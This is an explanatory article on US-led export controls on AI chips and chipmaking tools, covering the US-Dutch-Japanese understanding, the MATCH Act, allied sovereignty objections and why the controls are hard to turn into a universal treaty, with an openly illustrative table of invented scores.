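# Why US-led export controls on AI chips are hard to turn into a universal regime

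## What are the chip controls, and what would a universal version be?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, where some of those machines are built, have added their own restrictions. These measures are export controls, laws that require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods to certain buyers or countries. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The chip controls cover dual-use goods, and a handful of supplier states apply them to China without a treaty.

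Some researchers would like to use these controls as the basis for a worldwide agreement, like the one states made for nuclear material in the 1960s. Whether that could work depends on what the controls cover, how they operate, and what "universal" means, since the word has at least three meanings here that are easy to confuse.

### The goods and the firms that make them

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built to train and run large AI models in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips with specialised software, but a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon discs called wafers. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. The machines in these factories are called chipmaking tools. The most important are lithography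 machines, which shine light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the silicon. Others lay down thin layers of material, etch them away or measure the result.

At several of these steps buyers have almost no choice of supplier. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration across the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging contributes 8,100 by itself. The figures below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

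| Step | Share of the leading firms | Index | Where those firms sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, finished product | 86%, one firm | not given | United States |
| Chip design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | mainly United States |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | 92% in Taiwan | not given | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 100%, three firms | 4,174 | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
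| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | Netherlands |

Other companies hold the remaining tenth of the packaging market, but none has a process comparable to TSMC's in scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements.

Much of the diplomacy concerns lithography. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists five types. The most advanced is extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Next are three kinds of deep ultraviolet (DUV), and then I-line, which was already common in the mid-1980s. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, are older technology than EUV, but a skilled factory can use them to make fairly advanced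 chips, so whether the controls should cover them is disputed. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that project the pattern. American firms lead in other tools, such as those for depositing and etching layers, and Japanese firms also supply much of the silicon and the light-sensitive chemicals.

A factory needs all of these together, along with spare parts and service engineers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that access to one class of machine is not enough if another essential class is missing. Each supplier state can therefore stall an advanced factory in China, at least for a time, but none can count on doing so alone for long, since firms elsewhere may learn to fill the gap. CSIS judged in early 2023 that China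 would probably need decades to replace American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These estimates are rough, but they explain why Washington sought partners.

The allied hold is also narrower than the table may suggest, because it covers only advanced chips and the tools for making them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counts factories of every kind and finds that nearly 90 per cent of world chipmaking capacity is in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. China is thus already a major chip producer. According to Akimitsu, it also makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

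### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the export rules for dual-use goods. Its control list describes products in technical terms. If a product fits a description, the exporter may need a licence, depending on where the product is going, who will use it and for what. The Bureau also publishes how it will treat applications. It may review them "case-by-case", with the outcome open, or apply a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. CSIS regards a presumption of denial as a ban in practice.

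CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes three kinds of control besides lists of goods. End-user controls apply to firms and institutions that the Bureau names on its Entity List, such as the Chinese company Huawei. End-use controls apply to a purpose, so an ordinary machine may need a licence if it will help make an advanced chip. Services controls apply to the work of people and companies, even when they transfer no listed product.

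The Bureau used all four on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), put high-performance chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools on the control list. It required licences for goods going to any Chinese factory that makes chips beyond set thresholds:

- logic chips, which do the computing, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better;
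- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less;
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds faced a presumption of denial. The US reviewed applications for multinational-owned factories in China case by case, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year permissions to keep buying. American citizens and firms needed a licence to provide any support for advanced chip production in China.

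CSIS explains that the 14-nanometre plants of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, faced a presumption of denial for every kind of American tool. SMIC's 28-nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose tools, but not the 11 types used only for advanced production. A Chinese firm could therefore keep its access to older technology by giving up on the newest. The licence requirement for finished AI chips, by contrast, was a countrywide control that applied to every customer in China, civilian or military.

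The Bureau's official justification was military. It argued that China uses such chips to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to watch its own population. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, gave a broader aim. In remarks quoted by CSIS, she described the United States as a couple of years ahead of China in AI and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The difference matters for any attempt to generalise the rules, because other states can share a worry about weapons more easily than an interest in keeping one country ahead.

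### American authority over foreign goods

Ordinarily a state licenses what leaves its own territory. The United States goes further, and it does so by two routes.

US export rules can apply to foreign-made goods in two ways. First, they apply to a foreign machine shipped to China by a foreign seller if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Below that share they normally do not. Second, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology or software. A processor with no American parts still comes under US rules if the key machines in the Taiwanese factory that made it derive from American technology. Almost every advanced factory has such machines, so the rule covers almost every AI chip in the world.

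ASML's NXT:1980Di, a mid-range Dutch DUV immersion machine, illustrates both routes. In September 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for the next model up, the NXT:2000i, and more advanced models, but not for the 1980Di. American rules did not cover the 1980Di either. The Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips reported that ASML's products had been exempt because they contained less than 25 per cent American content.

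In October 2023 the Bureau removed the exemption for this class of machine. The rule, now in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets the threshold for controlled American content at zero when the machine will be used to make advanced chips, "unless the country from which the foreign-made item was first exported" has the machine on its own export control list. A 1980Di with 10 per cent controlled American content would have been outside US rules before the change. Afterwards, a single controlled part was enough to bring it under them if the customer was an advanced Chinese factory. ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that only a limited number of plants were affected. Still, it now had to satisfy two governments, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty,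 according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*.

The Dutch government put the machine on its own list in September 2024. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences from then on. ASML called this a technical change, but it also mattered politically, because the Netherlands regained the power to decide by adopting the control that the United States wanted.

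Press reports tend to attribute this episode to the foreign direct product rule, though strictly it depended on the content threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the direct product rule more fully to chipmaking tools in December 2024. The Bureau now claimed authority over certain foreign tools going to China if they merely contain a chip from a plant with American equipment, and it said exporters should presume that any chip came from such a plant. A modern lithography machine contains many chips, so on this reasoning the rule would cover nearly every foreign tool. But the Bureau waived the licence requirement for sellers in a list of allied countries and in countries with equivalent controls. The Netherlands was exempt because Washington expected it to follow with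 its own rules, according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States acted alone in October 2022, after consulting its allies, and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. In October 2023 the Bureau tightened the chip limits because Nvidia had been selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that trained AI models nearly as well. The December 2024 rules added high-bandwidth memory and more tools. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers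 data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December 2026 the MATCH Act, which could further restrict ASML's sales to China, was still a bill. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

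### Three meanings of "universal"

Universal chip controls could mean that every state able to supply advanced chips or tools applies the same controls. They could also mean that every importing state faces the same test and gets the goods if it passes, or that all states, or nearly all, endorse the rules through a treaty or the United Nations.

Each can exist without the others. All the supplier states could agree to cut off a single country, which would create common supplier controls without an equal test. The United States could act alone to set one security standard for every foreign buyer. Nearly every state has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which permits five members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

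The chip controls come closest to common supplier controls. Geography makes such controls easier. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that the companies at the critical steps are in the United States and four places friendly to it: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps have only one company. Nuclear exporters had a harder task, since 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

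Even the main supplier countries do not apply the same controls. CSIS finds that no US ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Nor does any ally apply a China-wide control on advanced chips, with the partial exception of Taiwan. The Dutch and Japanese governments require export licences for their lithography machines for all destinations and decide each application separately. They need not publish how strict they are with China, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Dutch, Japanese and US policies match. A common policy among suppliers is feasible if "suppliers" means only the five places with the leading firms, but a definition covering every state that makes AI chips would include China, which is unlikely to join an embargo against itself.

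An equal test for buyers is much further off. The October 2022 rules treated factories in China differently based partly on the owner's nationality. A Chinese company faced a presumption of denial, while a South Korean company with comparable equipment got case-by-case review. The Chinese company could not earn different treatment by passing an inspection or meeting a safety standard. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" shows what an equal test might look like. States that accept verified safeguards on AI development could import advanced chips in large numbers, and other states could not.

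The controls have no worldwide endorsement. The Bureau acts under an American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its partners act under their own laws.

The US rules apply around the world. In 2022 the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covered goods bound for China. The current text covers chips "destined to any location worldwide", and the Bureau kept that wording in November 2026 when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a German customer therefore falls under US authority, although neither party is American. The sale may well not need a licence, because the regulations treat authority over a product separately from the duty to get a licence. But the Bureau decides which sales need one, and it can change that decision without asking Taiwan or Germany.

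Belfield calls the result a "de facto non-proliferation regime" that affects the entire global market. It is de facto because states whose companies obey the foreign direct product rule, unlike members of a treaty, have not agreed to its duties, cannot hold other states to theirs and have no say in amendments. The companies comply because they depend on American technology and customers, though their governments may object. Close allies do object. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed unilateral measures with effects outside the country that adopts them during a visit to Beijing on 25 November 2026, and insisted that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

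## How does the US-Dutch-Japanese arrangement work, and why do the allies resist a binding one?

The Dutch and Japanese controls stem from an understanding the two governments reached with the United States in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that even "deal" was too strong a word because some details were still unsettled. None of the three governments has published the understanding, so outsiders have had to infer its contents from a few official remarks, Washington's needs at the time, and the rules the two allies later wrote.

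### What the three governments agreed

People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that Washington got the two things it wanted. Dutch and Japanese companies would not "backfill", meaning sell China the kinds of tools that American companies could no longer sell, and they would stop selling China their advanced lithography machines.

The promise not to backfill mattered because the American controls gave Dutch and Japanese companies a new reason to compete in the tools that American firms dominated. Before October 2022, a company that tried this would have spent billions of dollars on development to win a small and probably unprofitable share of the market. Once the Americans had to leave China, the same company could hope for a monopoly there, and might later use it to take customers from American firms in other countries. The controls would then have deprived American firms of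 a major market and barely slowed China.

The three governments had to decide which lithography machines counted as advanced. CSIS reasoned in early 2023 that they had probably included immersion DUV as well as EUV, because the October 2022 rules targeted chips of the 16-nanometre generation and an official US commission had already identified both types as the machines to withhold for that purpose. The Dutch rules later mostly matched this, though at first they left out mid-range immersion machines such as the NXT:1980Di. CSIS also thought the understanding likely covered lithography components, and considered it more speculative that it covered expert advice to Chinese factories.

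It is harder to tell what the United States offered in return. It had already barred its own toolmakers from part of the Chinese market, which showed the allies that it was willing to bear the kind of costs it was asking them to bear. In December 2022 it had also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. That made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign parts and so to replace ASML or its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. The United States also kept quiet about the arrangement, as the allies had asked.

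The allies wanted secrecy because China has often used trade restrictions to punish other governments, and a signed text about China would have invited more of them. Tan Jian, then China's ambassador to the Netherlands, warned in an interview that Dutch alignment with Washington "will not be without consequences", according to CSIS's legal study of allied export controls. Keeping the understanding informal also let ministers carry it out under existing law, which suited a Dutch coalition with a thin majority in parliament.

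### How Japan and the Netherlands wrote it into their rules

Both governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its control list, with effect from July. The Netherlands published a regulation in June that took effect in September, and extended it to the 1980Di class a year later. Japan announced controls on another 21 items in January 2025, and the Dutch rules have also covered some measuring and testing equipment since April 2025.

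Chinese factories used the months between announcement and enforcement to buy chipmaking tools. The CSIS legal study cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China's imports of these tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The totals include tools that the new rules do not cover, so part of the rise may be ordinary growth. A machine that arrived before enforcement can still make chips for years if somebody services it, which is one reason servicing has become so contentious.

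Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister at the time, called her government's policy "country-neutral". Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did not have "one particular country in mind". Any selection happens during licensing, when Dutch officials consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

Both governments' controls are neutral on paper, and only the Dutch treatment of EUV machines offers good evidence that they target China in practice. The Dutch government stopped granting licences to export those machines to China in 2019, well before the understanding, and it has allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service the ones already there. Japan's practice appears milder. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Tokyo would not apply a presumption of denial, and about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking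 tools still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. Many of those tools may be older models that need no special licence, so the sales figure alone does not prove leniency.

### What Dutch and Japanese law allow

The law does not prevent the Dutch and Japanese governments from doing more, so their caution needs another explanation. CSIS's earlier legal study correctly finds that they can control goods on their own even if those goods are missing from the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agrees on such lists by consensus. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a CSIS commentary on the MATCH Act, holds that neither government can do so.

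The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or that can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to a set formula. This includes EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres. Immersion machines also fall outside the feature-size limit because the formula ignores multiple patterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines. The Netherlands therefore went beyond Wassenaar when it began to require licences for immersion machines in 2023. Japan also went beyond it by controlling 23 types of tool that were on no multilateral list.

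The Dutch and Japanese governments both relied on existing laws. The Dutch cited Article 9 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, under which a member state may control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan cited Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which permits controls on exports that would obstruct international peace and security. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use a much narrower article, limited to weapons of mass destruction, and thought American officials stressed China's nuclear programme partly to remind the Dutch of that article. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have also adopted national controls in recent years.

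EU countries, including the Netherlands, have no equivalent of the American Entity List, so they could cut off a named Chinese company only through sanctions, which need the agreement of all member states. German officials told CSIS that they would also need sanctions to single out one country. Japan keeps a list of foreign companies, but it covers only those with links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Netherlands and Japan can restrict the work of engineers and consultants only in similarly narrow cases.

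The allies can therefore restrict sales of almost any type of machine, but they cannot easily restrict sales to a particular customer. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that, as a result, Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

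Members of Congress want to close that gap by law. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026. Unlike the Dutch and Japanese rules, the bill names the countries it targets. Its "countries of concern" are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State may add others from an existing US list.

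The bill covers a tool or component if US law can reach it and no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. The first condition excludes very little, because a single controlled American part is enough, as is a single chip from a factory with American equipment. Some tools are covered automatically, including everything that already needs a licence for a country of concern. The bill also covers every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so an older machine would be treated the same as the newest one. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip on top of another.

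**Chinese firms.** The preamble lists 15 companies, including SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and toolmakers such as SMEE and Naura, but the list is only a "sense of Congress" and has no legal force. The bill's binding definition of a "covered facility" is very broad. It includes any factory in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, and any facility that has ever belonged to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, whatever the facility makes. As introduced, the bill would therefore end the access to general-purpose tools that SMIC's 28-nanometre plants kept under the October 2022 rules. Factories that foreign companies such as Samsung already own and run in China are exempt from the ban on covered tools.

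US officials would have to ask every allied country that makes covered tools for both a countrywide ban on those tools and a refusal to supply or service anything within reach of US law at a covered facility. An ally may meet either demand through other measures "having the same practical effect". The Netherlands could probably meet the first without naming China, by keeping its neutral list and rejecting the Chinese applications. The second demand concerns customers, and Dutch law has no ready instrument for controlling sales on that basis.

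As introduced, the bill gives allies a 150-day deadline. Later in April, Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a somewhat softer replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Substitute, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
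| Licence policy for covered tools | denial | presumption of denial |
| List of Chinese firms in the preamble | 15 firms | none |
| Immersion DUV machines | named, all models | reached through US control-list entries |
| Expiry | after five years | after five years |

The substitute still covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an older law, as well as all Chinese toolmakers. Both versions allow an extension only if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps", and both require US officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. The reporting requirement is evidently a response to the buying rush of 2023.

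If an ally did not comply, US agencies would have to apply the controls themselves to tools from that country. This needs little new legal theory, since the December 2024 rules already cover such tools but exempt sellers in certain allied countries. The substitute's options include removing those exemptions and restricting the American components that allied machines need. The Commerce Department would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. If the ally later adopted matching controls, the agencies could lift the American ones, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

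The bill directs only American officials, so it formally imposes no duty on the Netherlands or Japan. An allied government can refuse, but its companies would then come under American rules, so refusing would achieve little except to move the decision to Washington.

In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, and leaders expected to release the defence package within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,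 2026). The MATCH Act appears to be one of the three measures, but it was not yet law on 5 December, and it was unclear which deadline the final version would contain. In late November, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days.

### What the allies stand to lose

ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 per cent in the United States, according to the CSIS commentary. The Chinese share has since fallen to about 20 per cent for 2026, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Digitimes reporting. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that ASML might become unable to do business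 in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). His warning is plausible for ASML's most important business there, because the bill covers spare parts and repairs as well as new machines.

Japanese toolmakers may have even more at stake, because about half of their 2024 sales were to China. That figure is an upper limit on their exposure, since it includes many kinds of tools that the bill might not restrict. Still, the public protest has been mainly Dutch and European.

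The damage could also spread to chip buyers. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that a sudden halt to deliveries or servicing would reduce their output of memory chips during a worldwide shortage. Memory prices rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Europe, which plans to triple its data-centre capacity within seven years, would have to pay those prices, as would American cloud companies.

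### Who decides, and who gets punished

The Netherlands has already accepted losses in China for the sake of security, so money explains only part of the dispute. In 2024 Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, justified the extra controls on ASML's machines by citing the growing security risks of exporting them. The Dutch intelligence service calls China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. The Hague and Washington have fairly close views of the danger, but they disagree about who should decide how to respond.

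Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that, if the bill became law, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it. The bill gives the administration little discretion to agree, because it obliges the agencies to act once the deadline and any extension have passed. The Trump administration did announce in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but that was a regulation, and a statute is harder to ignore.

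Dutch politicians oppose the MATCH Act, and other Europeans have taken their side. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while appearing with President Emmanuel Macron of France (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (quoted by People's Daily Online). Dutch members of parliament wrote to their American counterparts that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). By 5 December, Jetten had announced that he would appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

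The European Union can protest, but it cannot negotiate a common export control on behalf of its members. The European Commission has acknowledged that it lacks the legal power to adopt uniform controls. Each national government keeps its own licensing authority, so each is individually exposed to Chinese retaliation.

The Dutch have recent experience of this. Nexperia, a Dutch company under Chinese ownership, makes billions of simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Dutch government took back control of Nexperia partly because of American pressure connected with that rule. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortage stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. The United States has since delayed the rule.

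The case is imperfect evidence about the MATCH Act, because the Dutch government intervened in the running of a company, which is a more direct provocation than refusing an export licence. But it does show how US controls can end up hurting allies. A US rule contributed to the Dutch decision, China's retaliation hit a Dutch firm, and a Japanese carmaker lost production in a country that had no part in the dispute. China has since given itself broader legal powers to respond, including supply-chain regulations issued in April 2026.

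CSIS adds that allied governments have less confidence in the United States than they had in 2023. It cites American tariffs on European goods, threats against a NATO ally, and the loss of experienced Bureau of Industry and Security staff who had negotiated earlier agreements. The bill is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. Washington began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China in January 2026, and a few months later Congress was asking the Netherlands to refuse China chipmaking machines. An ally that accepted a binding rule would want the United States to be bound as well.

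### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters argue that voluntary cooperation has left too many gaps and that American companies lose business because of them. The text calls for a "level global playing field". The supporters have a point. If an American toolmaker must refuse an order from a Chinese factory but a Japanese competitor may accept it, China still gets the tool, the American firm loses the sale and the control achieves nothing. The substitute also forbids US officials to grant extensions that would harm American companies' technological leadership relative to allied companies.

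Export controls leave a gap if they don't cover what a country's companies make abroad, because any firm that can build a plant elsewhere can easily get around them. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited in the CSIS legal study, Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan claimed no authority over what its companies made abroad. ASML could hardly move its main factories quickly, but makers of simpler tools and parts might be able to.

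Supporters also expect the bill to work. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," said Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in April. That overstates the case, since China already makes chips in great quantity, but it does depend on foreign lithography. CSIS estimates that domestic producers meet only about 1 per cent of China's lithography needs. ASML argues that a full cutoff would push China to develop its own machines faster. Since December 2025 China has required its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home, with temporary waivers for some foreign-owned plants, so the effort to replace ASML is under way whether or not Congress acts. Neither side has strong evidence for how much a ban would speed it up.

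The MATCH Act's sponsors have some reason to think that pressure works. As Stan notes, the Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023 and still introduced its own that year. It did the same with the 1980Di in 2024. But the earliest Dutch concession came in 2019, when the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Dutch leadership to restrict EUV exports by showing it classified intelligence on the dangers of letting China have the technology. In a 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry then argued that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The MATCH Act would use a deadline instead of this kind of persuasion, which left the Dutch with a policy they were ready to defend as their own.

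### What this means for a wider membership

The Dutch government is willing to join American initiatives that leave export licensing under its control. In June 2026, two months after the MATCH Act appeared, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the supply chains for chips and AI. Membership is non-binding, so governments can take part in joint projects and consultations and still decide every export licence themselves. The Netherlands joined within half a year of fighting a strict arrangement with the US on much the same subject.

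Germany and South Korea, which also supply the chip industry, have been more hesitant than the Dutch. Germany makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, and it was reluctant when American officials asked it in early 2024 to block shipments of such parts to China. That July, it added some chipmaking tools to its national control list. South Korea had adopted so few comparable controls by December 2024 that the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory. CSIS had said in early 2023 that the US-Dutch-Japanese understanding would last only if both countries joined.

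All of these governments are American allies or close partners, and several share Washington's worries about China. If even they reject a binding rule, states that trade heavily with China and have no alliance with the United States are unlikely to accept one. The comparison is imperfect, because only a few countries make chipmaking tools and risk losing the sales that ASML fears losing. But any government can object on grounds of sovereignty, and a small importer without a company like ASML would have far less influence over how Washington wrote the rules.

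The allies have also turned down a rule that one partner would write, interpret and enforce, but they have not been offered a negotiated treaty. Sefcovic's demand that allies agree on controls leaves room for common obligations if members have a say in them and the United States accepts the same limits. Such an agreement would take more than 240 days to negotiate, and Chinese factories could keep buying in the meantime.

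## Why can controls aimed at China not be rewritten as rules for everyone?

A negotiated treaty would meet the Dutch objection that Washington decides alone. It would not settle what to do about China, which would also have to sign if the rules were to be universal in the full sense. The controls deliberately withhold something from China, and it is hard to see why China would agree to that. The argument has five steps:

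1. A rule binds a state only if the state has consented to it or the UN Security Council has imposed it.
2. China can veto a Security Council decision.
3. A state consents only if it expects to be better off inside the agreement than outside.
4. The purpose of the chip controls is to keep China behind the United States in AI.
5. Any change that would win China's consent would therefore weaken the controls.

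The points about consent and the veto are settled law, with small exceptions. The claim about when states consent is a simplification. The claim about purpose is disputed, and most of the argument depends on it.

### Consent and the veto

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force, but the states that drafted the convention declined to extend this rule to economic pressure. The United States could therefore push a small importer into a chip treaty by threatening to withhold chips, and the treaty would still be valid.

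Customary international law forms from what states generally do and accept as law, and it can bind states that have signed no treaty. But it does not bind a state that persistently objected while the custom was forming, and China has objected to the chip controls since they began.

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, and it has done so on exports. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to maintain export controls that help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. China voted for it. All five permanent members feared such groups getting these weapons, and the resolution targeted none of the five. A chip resolution against China would need nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, so China could veto it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends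 a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures.

In principle, 190 countries could sign a treaty without China, but the result would still be a coalition like today's, only much larger. It would leave out one of the world's main chip producers, which could sell to any buyer the members refused.

### An example with invented numbers

The table below gives made-up scores for four arrangements. A higher score means a government likes the arrangement better. The scores are comparable only within a column.

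| Arrangement | United States | Ally that makes tools | State that buys chips | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls, no treaty | 6 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Treaty under which every member refuses China | 7 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| Treaty that supplies any state that passes inspection | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The same treaty, plus Chinese concessions to the United States | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The present controls have an American score of 6, with 5 points for the lead over China and 1 for safety. A treaty of refusal would add a point because other states would help with enforcement. An inspection treaty would remove all 5 points for the lead but raise the safety score to 4, since inspectors would see inside Chinese data centres as well.

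China rejects the treaty of refusal because it would get −6, which is worse than the −5 it has now. It would gladly accept the inspection treaty, but the United States would get 4 from that treaty instead of its present 6, so it does not offer it. The ally and the buyer would also like the inspection treaty best, but they cannot bring it about because the United States controls the supply of chips.

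If Washington threatened to cut off the buyer's chip supply, the buyer would sign the treaty of refusal, because it would score 1 point by signing and −3 if cut off. The same threat would be less effective against China, because the United States already withholds much of what it could. It could still tighten the controls on tools, as the MATCH Act would, but its main offer to China is relief from the controls.

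The argument against a universal rule depends most on how much the United States values its lead. If the lead is worth less than 3 points to the United States, the present controls score less than 4 and Washington should prefer the inspection treaty.

The last row shows another weakness in the argument. If China made concessions, perhaps on raw materials or military uses of AI, that lowered its own score by 3 points and raised that of the United States by 3, all four governments would be better off than they are now. The controls would be weaker, as the argument predicts, but the United States would accept that because it had received something else.

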